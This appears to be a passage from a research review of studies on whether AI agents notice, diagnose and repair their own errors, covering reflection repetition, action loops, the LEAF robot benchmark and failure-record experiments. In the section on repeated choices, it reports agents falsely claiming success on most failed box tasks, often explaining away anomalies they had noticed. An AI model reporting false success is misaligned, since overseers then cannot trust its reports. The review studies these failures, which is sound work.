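Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from chance, not from models finding and repairing their errors. The overall pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but, as in Renze and Guven's experiment, it could not have fallen. Results were similar with and without advice, which gives their conclusion some support. The repetition rate gives it less, because it covers only failed retries and can't show why the others succeeded.

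Some of the excess may also come from differences between models. Suppose one model always copies old puzzles and another always writes puzzles that are too complicated. Each would repeat its category every time, but shuffling their labels together would give a chance rate of 50%. Repetition would then look far above chance even though each model was only making its usual mistake. Weatherhead and colleagues' baseline has this problem because they pooled all eight models when they shuffled. Shuffling within each model would reduce it.

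The grading adds more uncertainty. Three of the eight models being tested also judged every question, and a question failed if any one of them rejected it. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the sample and agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they resolved their disagreements, their agreement with the model graders was 0.54. A grader that misclassified every riddle as an old one would reject the original and its replacement for the same reason, which would make repetition look more common than it is, while random grading mistakes would make it look less common.

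One case does look like a real failure of diagnosis. o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially and wrote that it was widely shared but not part of the test, when it is one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, the model produced the same riddle and justified it again. Its answers already took the rule against copying into account, so advice to follow the rule could not help while the model wrongly treated the riddle as allowed.

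Weatherhead and colleagues contrast the models with people, who often catch their mistakes as they work, but did not test any people on this task. Inventing a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer is hard, and people might also keep producing variations of the bat-and-ball problem.

### Reflections that repeat themselves

An agent can also write the same reflection after every failure. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, measured this with a Reflection Repetition Rate:

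(later reflections that closely match any earlier one) / (all reflections − 1).

Two reflections match if their character-level similarity is at least 0.85. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four match an earlier one, its repetition rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or more.

The measure was applied to old records of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks, and its memory was frozen on 16 of them. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one case, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

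A result of exactly zero is surprising, since the environment restated the task at the start of every attempt. The agent may have fixated on the wrong object, as Dixit and colleagues believe. But matching the records to the wrong tasks would produce the same result, and the researchers describe no check for that. They also don't report how often reflections on the other 34 tasks named the right object.

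Frozen tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, but part of this difference comes from how repetition is measured, because each new reflection has more earlier ones to match. If any two reflections had a 10% chance of matching, the second would match an earlier one 10% of the time and the tenth would do so 61% of the time. Long runs would have higher rates even if the agent's tendency to repeat itself never changed. Dixit and colleagues do not correct for this or compare the rate with the one expected by chance.

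#### Better reflections, few extra solutions

Dixit and colleagues then tried to repair the reflections. A program searched the record of each failed attempt for repeated actions and actions that had no effect. The reflection prompt then included these actions, the task description and an instruction to name the exact objects involved. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10.

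Even so, the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with two for an agent without any memory. GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary prompt named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, and it also solved two. Naming the object shows that the model has identified the task correctly, but it doesn't explain why the last attempt failed.

It isn't clear that the repaired agent did better than the original. Dixit and colleagues write that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but they also list how many attempts it took to solve each task, and for 12 tasks that number is below ten. If the list is right, the repair made the results worse.

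The paper presents two tasks as evidence that memory harmed the agent's performance. With its reflections, the agent took seven attempts on one task and eight on the other, but with its memory wiped it took one attempt on each. If this means it succeeded on its very first attempt, the missing reflections can't be the reason, because a Reflexion agent has no reflections on its first attempt either.

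In a smaller test on four Python problems, the average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44 after the repair, but only because the agent solved two problems immediately and wrote no reflections on them, which counted as zero repetition. On the other two problems, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

*BenchTrace* (2026) tests reflections more directly, by checking them against known failures. Agents were better at avoiding a failure later if they had detected it, located the step where it happened and diagnosed its cause. Detection alone made no difference, and locating the right step without the right diagnosis was, if anything, followed by less success. Failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid, so this doesn't prove that the diagnosis helped. But the method does separate right reflections from wrong ones, which a repetition rate can't do because it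 also counts repeated correct diagnoses.

### Agents in a loop

Some agents repeat an action many times within a single attempt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, tested whether models would break out of such a loop:

1. They ran agents, including ones built on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B, on web tasks and used a text search to find runs with repeated actions.
2. They checked by hand that the agent was at fault and the website was working.
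3. They froze the run at the third repeat of the action, and in some cases at the sixth.
4. They gave the frozen record to each model they were testing and asked for the next action.
5. A judge model, o4-mini, gave 0 if the model repeated the action, 1 if it changed the action without mentioning the loop, and 2 if it recognised the loop and changed the action.

In one run, an agent looking for an old order had clicked three times on a link that did not exist. Each time it gave a sensible reason, such as needing to go to the second page. A model choosing the next step could click the nonexistent link again, or note that the link had done nothing and try a different one. Zhang and colleagues gave only partial credit to a model that clicked the right link without noticing the loop, because the change might have been a coincidence.

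The models, all now old, repeated the action in 21% to 59% of cases. DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated it least often, though some records were too long for it, and Llama 3.1 70B most often. GPT-4o repeated it in 35% of cases. Judging by its average score, GPT-4o changed course without mentioning the loop in about 17% of cases and recognised the loop in about 49%.

Freezing the run gives every model the same starting point, but the loops came from runs that had already gone wrong, so the results don't show how often an agent would enter a loop. Most of the models were also continuing a loop that another model had started, and a model may continue a pattern simply because it is in the context. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

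#### Whether people would have stopped

Zhang and colleagues chose the third repeat because, they write, it "already exceeds typical bounds of human trial-and-error". They collected no human data to support this, and studies of people using computers suggest the limit is less clear.

Web designers call repeated clicks on something that doesn't respond "rage clicks". Microsoft Clarity's *Rage clicks* explains how its software finds them in recordings of website visits, and suggests that they may be a sign of frustration or a broken page.

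Beginning programmers provide better evidence. *A First Look at Novice Compilation Behaviour Using BlueJ* (Jadud, 2005) recorded 63 university students each time they compiled their Java code, the step that checks it for syntax errors. Missing semicolons made up 18% of all errors, but about half of the missing-semicolon errors were followed by another one. Often this was a new mistake elsewhere in the program, since BlueJ shows only one error at a time. In 21% of cases, though, it was the same error on the same line, and the student had not changed the code.

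*Methods and Tools for Exploring Novice Compilation Behaviour* (Jadud, 2006) describes a student's session that closely resembles the agent failures. The student, given the name Neville, has put a line of code just before an opening bracket instead of just after it. The compiler reports that it expected a semicolon. Neville adds a semicolon on the wrong line and gets the same error. He adds another elsewhere, gets a different error, recompiles without changing anything and then removes the semicolon he just added. After 13 minutes, his code is back where it started. He takes about half an hour to swap the two lines, and someone may have told him the answer.

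Neville was one of the weaker students, and neither study measures how often people repeat the same useless action three times in a row. People might still stop repeating the action sooner than models do in the *MIRAGE-Bench* loops. Researchers could test this by giving people the same frozen records and asking for the next action.

Researchers could also borrow measures from studies of programming students. Jadud developed an Error Quotient based on the errors in successive compilations. *A New Metric to Quantify Repeated Compiler Errors for Novice Programmers* (Becker, 2016) proposed a Repeated Error Density, which works better for short sessions. Students who used an editor with clearer error messages had lower scores on both, which suggests that people also repeat fewer errors when the feedback is more informative.

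### When an agent has recovered from a similar error before

An agent may fix an error and then make the same kind of error later in the same attempt. *When to Intervene?*, an October 2026 study, examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents on web and desktop tasks. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Two newer models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one.

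The agents recovered without outside help from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). In 172 of these cases, the agent recovered without any visible diagnosis, as the record contains no clear point at which it recognised the error. For example, it might have switched back and forth between two product pages before choosing the right product.

To see whether agents learned from a recovery, the researchers paired each recovered error with every error that began after it in the same run.

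| Later error | Pairs | Later error recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% |
| All pairs | 613 | 56.8% |

The researchers suggest that experience explains the higher rate for same-type errors. But all 613 pairs begin with a recovery, so the 56.8% is not a baseline for agents without that experience. A better comparison would include errors of the same type that the agent met for the first time.

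Differences in difficulty between error types could also produce the gap. Suppose there are two equally common types of error, and an agent that learns nothing recovers from 90% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Because every pair starts with a recovery, the first error is usually an easy one. A second error of the same type is therefore usually easy too, and the agent recovers from it 76% of the time, compared with 39% for a second error of the other type, which is usually hard. The gap in this example is larger than the one in the study.

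The speed of recovery is somewhat better evidence, because it compares two errors of the same type. When the agent recovered from both, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of cases. Without learning, either recovery would be equally likely to be faster, so the expected share is 50% plus half the percentage of ties. Ties may be common, since half of all recoveries on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer, but nearly 59% of the pairs would have to be ties to produce a share of 79.4% without learning. The second recovery also has to finish before the run ends, which leaves out some slow ones and raises the share.

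Even if the agents learned to fix these errors, they didn't always learn to avoid them. In all 200 same-type pairs, the agent repeated a type of error after recovering from it. Without knowing how common each type was, it is hard to say whether this happened more often than it would by chance.

### What counts as the same error

These studies define a recurring error differently. Suppose the agent from the first section, which failed to open a lock by turning the key clockwise, turns it clockwise again with more force and describes the second failure in new words. Whether this counts as the same error may depend on the definition used.

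| What the researcher compares | Used by | Result for the harder turn |
|---|---|---|
| The category of the fault | Weatherhead and colleagues | Same, if the category is "wrong direction" |
| The characters in two reflections | Dixit and colleagues | Different, because the wording has changed |
| The exact action | Zhang and colleagues | Different, because the force has changed |

Only the category label shows that the failed strategy was repeated, but the researcher has to choose the right categories. If the categories were "too little force" and "too much force", the second failure might count as a new error. If the only category were "lock did not open", every failure after the first would count as a repeat.

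Comparing actions exactly needs less judgement, but small changes to an action can hide a repeat. Gumaan therefore uses two counts. The first includes only failed tool calls that match an earlier failed call character for character. The second puts each call's arguments into a standard order and ignores spacing, so it also catches repeats that differ only in those ways. Both counts would still miss an agent that retries a failed strategy with slightly different argument values.

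Comparing meanings can catch reworded errors, but it also finds many matches by accident. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that failed 142 of 500 tasks even though it could add a lesson after each failure. An embedding model compared descriptions of the failures and their causes, and any two with a similarity above 0.8 counted as related. By this standard, 81% of the failures were related to at least one later failure. Accidental matches could produce a figure this high, because an early failure has more than a hundred later ones to match. If any two failures had only a 4% chance of being related, about 82% would have at least one later match. More than half of the failures had at least five later matches, which is better evidence that some errors kept returning.

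A repeated action is not always a mistake. Some of the students who recompiled unchanged code may have done so to bring back the error message, which any stray click in BlueJ cleared.

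## Tasks with a hidden cause that blind repetition cannot solve

Researchers can't easily tell whether an agent has fixed an error when they don't know for certain what caused it. They can avoid this problem by planting the cause themselves. They build a task whose obvious approach must fail for a reason that they know and the agent doesn't, then let the agent try again. Because repeating the obvious approach will keep failing, success on a retry is better evidence that the agent found the reason.

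Xie and colleagues used this design in November 2026 for *LEAF*, the set of simulated robot tasks that includes the lock from the first section. Repeating a failed action does not solve these tasks. In one of them, a thin card lies flat on a board, where no gripper can pinch it. The agent has to slide the card to the edge of the board and grasp the part that sticks out.

### The traps and the results

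*LEAF* has 40 tasks, each in three versions, which makes 120 cases. The last two columns of the table give the share of cases solved on the first attempt.

| Hidden cause | Tasks | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset in every movement | 3 | The arm stops to one side of where the agent sends it | 89% | 100% |
| Disturbed objects | 10 | Lifting the ketchup knocks a box off the tray | 70% | 67% |
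| Approach that can't work | 4 | The card is too thin to pinch | 92% | 75% |
| Misleading shape | 5 | A clear lid covers a box | 20% | 20% |
| Hidden physical property | 12 | One end of a card is heavier, so the card tips off the shelf | 33% | 33% |
| Several traps in a row | 6 | A clear panel blocks a part, which the agent must later push on an unbalanced platform | 28% | 22% |

To check each case, Xie and colleagues ran two scripted programs on it. One was written with knowledge of the hidden cause and completed the task, so the task is possible. The other took the standard approach and failed.

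The agent controls the arm through commands. After each command it receives two camera images and the arm's position, but no touch feedback. It can correct mistakes during an attempt, but it learns whether it succeeded only when it declares the attempt finished or uses up its budget. It gets up to three attempts at each task and keeps the full record of earlier ones. In 34 of the tasks, the scene resets between attempts and the hidden cause stays the same. In the other six, each new attempt starts from the scene as the previous one left it.

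Xie and colleagues sorted the results by when the agent succeeded and whether it had to repair anything. The table gives the number of cases out of 120, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Solved cleanly at first attempt | Repaired and solved within first attempt | Solved at second or third attempt | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 52 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 39 | 42 | 21 |
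| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 51 | 33 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 28 | 33 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 9 | 20 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 9 | 15 | 96 |

Studying only retries would miss much of the strongest models' error correction, since most of their first-attempt successes included a repair. Agents were much worse at repairing damage to steps they had already completed. In the 13 tasks that track such steps, Astra undid a completed step in about half of its attempts and Opus in about a third. In those attempts, the agents restored everything they had undone at most a third of the time. They seldom checked a step again after marking it done in their plan.

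### Telling the agent more about its failure

Xie and colleagues then tested whether agents failed because they didn't know the cause or because they couldn't carry out the repair. They took eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties and collected each model's failed first attempts. A fresh agent received the record of a failed attempt and had one retry. Xie and colleagues varied how much else they told it, adding one piece of information at a time:

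- Failure alone: the agent learned only that the attempt had failed.
- Measured error: it also learned how far the result was from the goal, such as the distance between an object and its target.
- Hidden cause: it also learned what the physical obstacle was, but not what to do about it.
- Explicit fix: it also received a strategy that works in the simulator.

| Model | Runs at each level | Failure alone | Measured error | Hidden cause | Explicit fix |
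|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 43% | 53% | 93% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 29% | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 28% | 25% | 61% | 58% |

Opus succeeded in 28 of 30 runs when it knew the cause of the failure, but in 13 when it knew only that it had failed. It could nearly always carry out the repair, so its main weakness on these tasks was diagnosis.

The results for Astra are less clear. Its success rate rose from 29% to 71%, and half of that rise came when it was given the measured error, before it was told the cause. The measurement may have helped it diagnose the problem, or may only have let it correct its aim. Giving it the explicit fix raised its success rate again, so Astra may sometimes have identified the cause but chosen a poor remedy. However, this last rise amounts to only four runs.

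Sonnet failed in about two fifths of its runs even with the explicit fix, so execution must explain much of its trouble. It held the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus. Poor grasping doesn't always lead to failure, though. Astra held the object on its first grasp only 40% of the time, but within an attempt it fixed its own slips twice as often as Opus did.

Opus and Sonnet did slightly worse with the explicit fix than with the cause alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the prescribed steps too rigidly when something small went wrong. Chance could also explain the difference, which is three runs for Opus and one for Sonnet, since Sonnet's result changed 28% of the time when it repeated a case with the same feedback.

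The experiment has two other limits. It used each failed case twice, so Opus's 30 runs cover only 15 failures. Naming the cause can also make the remedy obvious. For example, an agent told that there is a lid on the box hardly needs to be told to remove it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the remedy being easier to choose.

#### One box with a clear lid

Three runs by Opus on the same case illustrate the effect of naming the cause. In the first run, described in the first section, Opus left the cubes on the transparent lid and reported success.

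A fresh agent then received the record and learned only that the attempt had failed. It commanded the arm to descend to 4.5 cm, but the arm stopped at 6.1 cm. The agent decided it had touched the front wall of the box. It moved the cube inward and tried again, but the arm stopped at the same height. It then concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box and spent the rest of its budget on small sideways adjustments.

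Another fresh agent learned that cubes released over the box were stopping on a lid. It closed its empty gripper and slowly lowered it until the gripper stopped, again at 6.1 cm. The agent then pushed the lid off the box and sorted all the cubes. Both agents got the same reading from the arm, but only the one that knew about the lid interpreted it correctly.

### The same test in software

Telling agents about a hidden obstacle also helped in *RoboQuest* (2026), another robot benchmark, as it did in *LEAF*. Frontier models failed most episodes but performed the physical skills reliably when given the hidden information.

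Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, planted obstacles in computer terminal tasks. They took a task that GPT-5.5 had solved, found an assumption the solution relied on, and broke it. For instance, if the solution saved a file to a certain folder, they could make that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed and an adapted one worked.

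On one set of 140 tasks, the change reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5% and Grok-4.20's from 71.9% to 35.5%. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average across the models tested. The test with advance warning is easier than *LEAF*'s, because an agent that knows about the obstacle from the start never has to give up a failed strategy.

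Singh and colleagues also recorded whether each agent recognised that something had changed, diagnosed the change and revised its strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok each recognised a change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. A judge built on GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, and it may have interpreted its own model's reasoning more easily. But Grok's success also dropped much more than GPT-5.5's, which is consistent with Grok diagnosing the change less often.

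### Choices that agents kept repeating

Xie and colleagues examined four *LEAF* tasks to see whether agents dropped the choice that had caused the failure. The middle column pools Astra, Opus, Sonnet and DeepSeek, except for the weighted card, where it covers only Astra and Opus.

| Task | Repeated choice | Success after learning the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Put cubes in a box with a clear lid | Left the lid on in 36 of 36 attempts | Opus: 3 of 4 |
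| Take a card with one heavy end off a shelf | Slid out the heavy end again in 10 of 11 retries | Astra and Opus: 9 of 9 |
| Stack boxes, one of them an empty carton | Caused another collapse in 15 of 17 retries | Opus: 4 of 4 |
| Put a phone in a box that fits it | Chose a box that was too short in 27 of 35 attempts | Opus: 6 of 6 |

These figures are compatible with the overall results, in which Astra solved 86.7% of the 120 cases within three attempts and Opus solved 82.5%. The four tasks make up only 12 of those cases, and they come from the two categories with the lowest first-attempt success among single-trap tasks. The clear lid accounts for three of the 16 cases that Astra never solved and three of Opus's 21. The 36 attempts appear to be every attempt that four models made on three versions of the task. If so, 12 were first attempts, and only 24 were retries in which an agent could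 have learned from a failure.

The repeated choices are still striking, especially with the card and the carton, where the failure was easy to see. On the two tasks with clear objects, the agents often didn't notice that they had failed. They claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts at putting the cubes or the phone in a box. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Telling Opus to check every goal before finishing raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

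Agents that use software tools can be misled in much the same way. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that a tool may return a wrong result in the correct format. The result looks normal and there is no error message, so the agent has no evidence that its plan failed. The model that made the mistake also writes the reflection, so it is likely to accept the result again.

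*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes such a case. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using a tool to search for files when the benchmark changed what the tool did, and it began returning an empty list. The model assumed it had searched for the wrong file name and kept calling the tool with different names. This explanation was reasonable at first, since an empty list is an ordinary result for a file search, but it became less reasonable with each further search.

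### What agents gain from the record of a failure

On the 34 *LEAF* tasks that reset, Xie and colleagues compared agents retrying with their full history to agents retrying without memory. Without memory, Astra's success rose from 45% on the first attempt to 62% within three, and Opus's rose from 44% to 58%. With the full history, Astra reached 86% and Opus 79%. History added 24.5 points for Astra and 21.6 for Opus, but only 12.7 for Sonnet and 10.8 for DeepSeek.

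The memory-free agents solved some cases even though blind repetition can't get past a trap. A fresh agent may happen to choose a different approach, or it may find the cause while it works. Memory-free retry is therefore a necessary control even when the obvious approach is certain to fail.

Xie and colleagues also varied what Opus could see when it retried the 57 cases it had failed at first.

| What the retrying agent could see | Solved within two more attempts |
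|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 14 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 22 |
| Images, verdicts and the robot's status replies | 29 |
| Everything, including its own commands, reasoning and notes | 36 |

The observations alone account for 15 of the 22 extra cases that Opus solved with its full history, so most of the benefit did not depend on anything the agent had written about its failure. Opus could still have diagnosed the failure from the images and measurements. Every version with some history also included the verdict, and no version included only the verdict, so part of the gain may come from knowing that the last approach had failed.

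This clear benefit from history is compatible with the mixed results for short written reflections in *VRL-Bench*. A full record contains the evidence an agent needs to correct a wrong explanation, but a short reflection may preserve only the explanation. The hidden cause in *LEAF* also stays the same, so measurements from a failed attempt remain useful. Model strength also matters, since frontier models gained the most in *LEAF* and *VRL-Bench* used small models.

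### Requiring a different choice on every retry

A simple way to stop agents from repeating a failed choice is to forbid it. Xie and colleagues tested two harnesses that do this, both with GPT-6.1 Sol. RPent, which they adapted from earlier work, starts each attempt in a new session with a written summary of the previous attempt. The agent must name a physical choice, such as which object it moves or where it grasps, and change it. LEAF-Lite, their own design, adds a similar rule to the agent's instructions. Under this rule, changing only the speed, the force or a small offset is not enough.

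| Harness | Solved at first attempt | Solved within three | First-attempt failures recovered (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.5% | 75.0% | 33 of 63 |
| RPent | 48.3% | 84.2% | 43 of 62 |
| LEAF-Lite | 52.5% | 90.0% | 45 of 57 |

Recovery improved with both harnesses, but we can't tell from the experiment how much the rule contributed. LEAF-Lite also includes instructions to test assumptions before doing anything irreversible, recheck completed steps, write factual notes and investigate surprises, and RPent has other rules too.

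The rule could also work without improving diagnosis. The card on the shelf has only two ends, so an agent forbidden to use the same end again will choose the right one next. The rule would be less useful, or even harmful, when speed really is the problem. In one *LEAF* task, for example, the agent has to find the right speed to push a cube so that it slides to a stop inside a square.

Xie and colleagues wrote LEAF-Lite after studying failures on these 40 tasks, then tested it on the same tasks. One of its suggestions, lowering the closed gripper slowly, is how the informed Opus agent found the clear lid. New tasks with different traps would be a fairer test.

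### A successful repair without a diagnosis

Even when the researcher has built a hidden cause into the task, an agent may succeed without finding it. With the sliding cube, for example, an agent can push harder whenever the cube stops short and never think about friction.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured diagnosis and repair separately. It used simulated networks of 20 invented genes, each with one planted fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent experimented on the network, named the fault, and then proposed a way to restore the network's healthy state. Given 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each restored all of them, but Opus named the right fault in only 11 and Sonnet in seven. Repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because an agent can often cancel a fault's effects by changing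 another gene further along the chain.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In 43 of the study's 60 networks, at least one other fault fitted the first symptoms, but an experiment could rule it out. The seven models ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these networks, yet they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records and two possible causes. When the researchers also supplied the result to expect from each cause, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could compare a result with a prediction but had trouble making the prediction.

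The agent with the clear lid may have had the same trouble. If the cube had reached the floor of the box, the arm would have stopped about two centimetres lower than it did. The agent could have used the arm's measured height to reject its explanation, but it did not work out what height to expect.

### Grading the diagnosis itself

*LEAF* mostly infers a diagnosis from what the agent does next. *BenchTrace* provides an answer key for checking written diagnoses directly. The key covers 1,821 records of agents working on six kinds of task, including text games, shopping and travel planning. Two models annotated the failures in each record, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important ones.

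The models had to say whether anything had gone wrong, at which steps, and why. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both now old, got the first part wrong for only about 6% of the records. This part was probably easy because most records contain at least one serious failure, so "yes" is nearly always right. Each model got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of its answers, and the other answers failed most often because the diagnosis was wrong.

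*BenchTrace* also tests whether the agent uses what it has learned. The agent first reflects on a record of a failure. The experimenters later place it in another run, just before the point where the same kind of failure occurred. Even after a fully correct reflection, agents avoided single-step errors only 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% otherwise.

The answer key is less certain than it would be if the causes had been planted. Before the expert stepped in, the two annotators' agreement on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the failures arose naturally, so they may be more typical of the mistakes agents make in ordinary use.

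### What human participants would add

*LEAF* has no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would have removed the clear lid. Studies of similar problems suggest that people can recover quickly but can also hold on to wrong beliefs.

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019), 94 people attempted puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world. They placed one tool, watched what happened, and could reset the scene to try again. People solved 81% of the puzzles and took 4.5 attempts on average. One puzzle was designed to defeat the obvious solutions. A participant first used a tool as a bridge, apparently expecting a ball to roll across it, then realised that they had to launch the ball and needed several more attempts to find out how. Unlike in *LEAF*, players could see all the objects that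 mattered.

Other experiments hide the cause. In *Generalization of Dexterous Manipulation Is Sensitive to the Frame of Reference*, adults lifted an object that looked symmetrical but had a brass block concealed on one side, much like the weighted bars in *LEAF*. In a related experiment in *Learned Manipulation at Unconstrained Contacts Does Not Transfer across Hands*, the object tilted on people's first lift, but they learned to compensate after about three lifts. Unlike *LEAF*'s agents, they could feel the object turning in their fingers.

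Children can be more stubborn. *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources* (Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea, 2020) describes earlier findings that children of about six try to balance every block at its middle, even if one end is heavier, and tend to treat the failures as exceptions. Evidence is more likely to change their minds when it comes with an explanation, just as *LEAF*'s agents did better when they knew the cause.

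To compare people with *LEAF*'s agents, researchers would need to give them the same camera images, commands and number of attempts, without touch feedback, and let them practise enough to use the controls. Because people can't forget a failed attempt, the comparison with memory-free agents would require new participants. If people also left the lid on, the trap may be too hard to detect from the images and arm readings. If they removed it after learning only that they had failed, while the models still needed to be told the cause, that would be good evidence that people are better at diagnosing this kind of error.

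## Experiments that alter the failure record or the stored lesson

In *LEAF*, Opus recovered from more failures when it could see more of its earlier attempts. To test whether one part of a record affects the next action, researchers can change only that part and keep the model, the task and the earlier steps the same. If the next action then changes by more than it usually varies, the altered text caused the change. A record of a failed action may make the agent either less or more likely to repeat it.

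### When a recorded failure makes repetition more likely

Gumaan measured the direction of the effect in small models that had to call software tools in a simulated office. In one example, the right call lists the events for "2026-09-19", and the wrong call gives the date as "September 19, 2026". Gumaan built the wrong calls by a fixed procedure, so the errors were the same for every model. The models wrote nothing in this test. Gumaan calculated the probability each model assigned to the wrong call before the attempt, and again after the harness had recorded the call and its error message.

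The corrective gain compares the two probabilities:

corrective gain = ln(probability before the failure) − ln(probability after it).

The gain is positive if the record made the failed call less likely, as harness designers intend, and negative if it made the call more likely.

Suppose a model can choose only between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. For these averages, the gain is

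ln 0.06 − ln 0.54 = −2.81 + 0.62 = −2.2,

which corresponds to a ninefold increase. Without the restriction to four candidates, the average gain was −17.38. This figure is much larger because any exact string of text is very unlikely before the model has seen it. It amounts to about −1.03 per token, and the increases multiply along the whole call. The gain was negative for all six models, and for the three that Gumaan also tested on repairing Python programs.

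#### Copying and meaning

The record could have this effect because it contains the text of the failed call or because of the meaning of the error message. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The rise from no record to the record with the neutral reply is the effect of copying, and the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply is the effect of meaning.

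For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, copying added 11.67 to the log-probability of the failed call and meaning added 2.24. The corrective gain is the negative of their sum, −13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

The effect of meaning should have been clearly negative if the models had read the error message and acted on it. It was slightly positive on tool calls, perhaps because the message named the tool and its argument again. It was slightly negative on program repair, so the error messages did push the models away from the faulty program, but the tendency to copy that program was far stronger.

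Language models have internal components that find an earlier stretch of text like the current one and copy what followed it, which makes it easy to repeat a call that has already appeared. In further tests on two of the models, repeating a call was even more likely if it had failed twice or if the error message quoted it. Making the message shorter or more detailed had no measurable effect. Most of the increase in the call's likelihood disappeared when the record showed a different wrong call.

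A higher probability does not always mean the model will repeat the call. If each model always chose its most probable output, it would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average. The three SmolLM2 models account for nearly all of these repeats, with rates of 43%, 41% and 27%, compared with 3%, 0% and 0% for the other three.

### Four ways to change the record

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks freely, always choosing its most probable output, and compared the ordinary record with four remedies. In these, the harness described the failure without quoting the call, blocked the model from writing a failed call again, told it not to repeat itself, or deleted the failed step. The numbers of solved tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

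| Change to the harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 24 | 31% | 29% |
| Describe the failure without the call | 8 of 24 | 16% | 8% |
| Ban the failed call | 10 of 24 | 8% | 12% |
| Describe and ban | 8 of 24 | 7% | 4% |
| Say "do not repeat" | 14 of 24 | 24% | 17% |
| Delete the failed step | 8 of 24 | 80% | 67% |

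The ban clearly reduced exact repetition, but the agent solved no more tasks. In one case, the agent tried to save a converted distance by passing code where the tool expected plain text. It made the same call five times with the ordinary record. Under the ban, it kept the faulty code and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument, so exact repeats fell to zero even though its strategy had not changed.

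Gumaan concludes that telling a model not to repeat itself does not reduce repetition. There are too few rollouts to establish this, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 12. The instruction was the only remedy that helped the agent solve more tasks, and Gumaan does not settle why.

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the exact context in which the model had made its mistake, and nothing else varied its output. The 80% repetition rate is about as high as this measure can go, since the first of five failures can't be a repeat.

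This result also limits what the negative corrective gain shows. When the agent had made the mistake itself, keeping the ordinary record led to fewer exact repeats than deleting it (31% versus 80%). The planted errors were calls that the models would not have chosen before seeing them, so the record could prompt a new mistake. By contrast, an agent's own failed call was already its first choice, and any change to the context gave it a chance to choose something else.

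### Repetition in larger models

Gumaan's models are all very small by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the SmolLM2 family, the gain was −23.9 for the smallest model and −13.9 for the largest. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan does not treat it as a forecast.

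To repeat the measurement on a larger model, researchers would need the probability it assigns to a specified string. The studies of larger models below instead count repeated actions or compare success rates. These measures can reveal a similar problem, but they can't show whether the model is copying the text or responding to its meaning.

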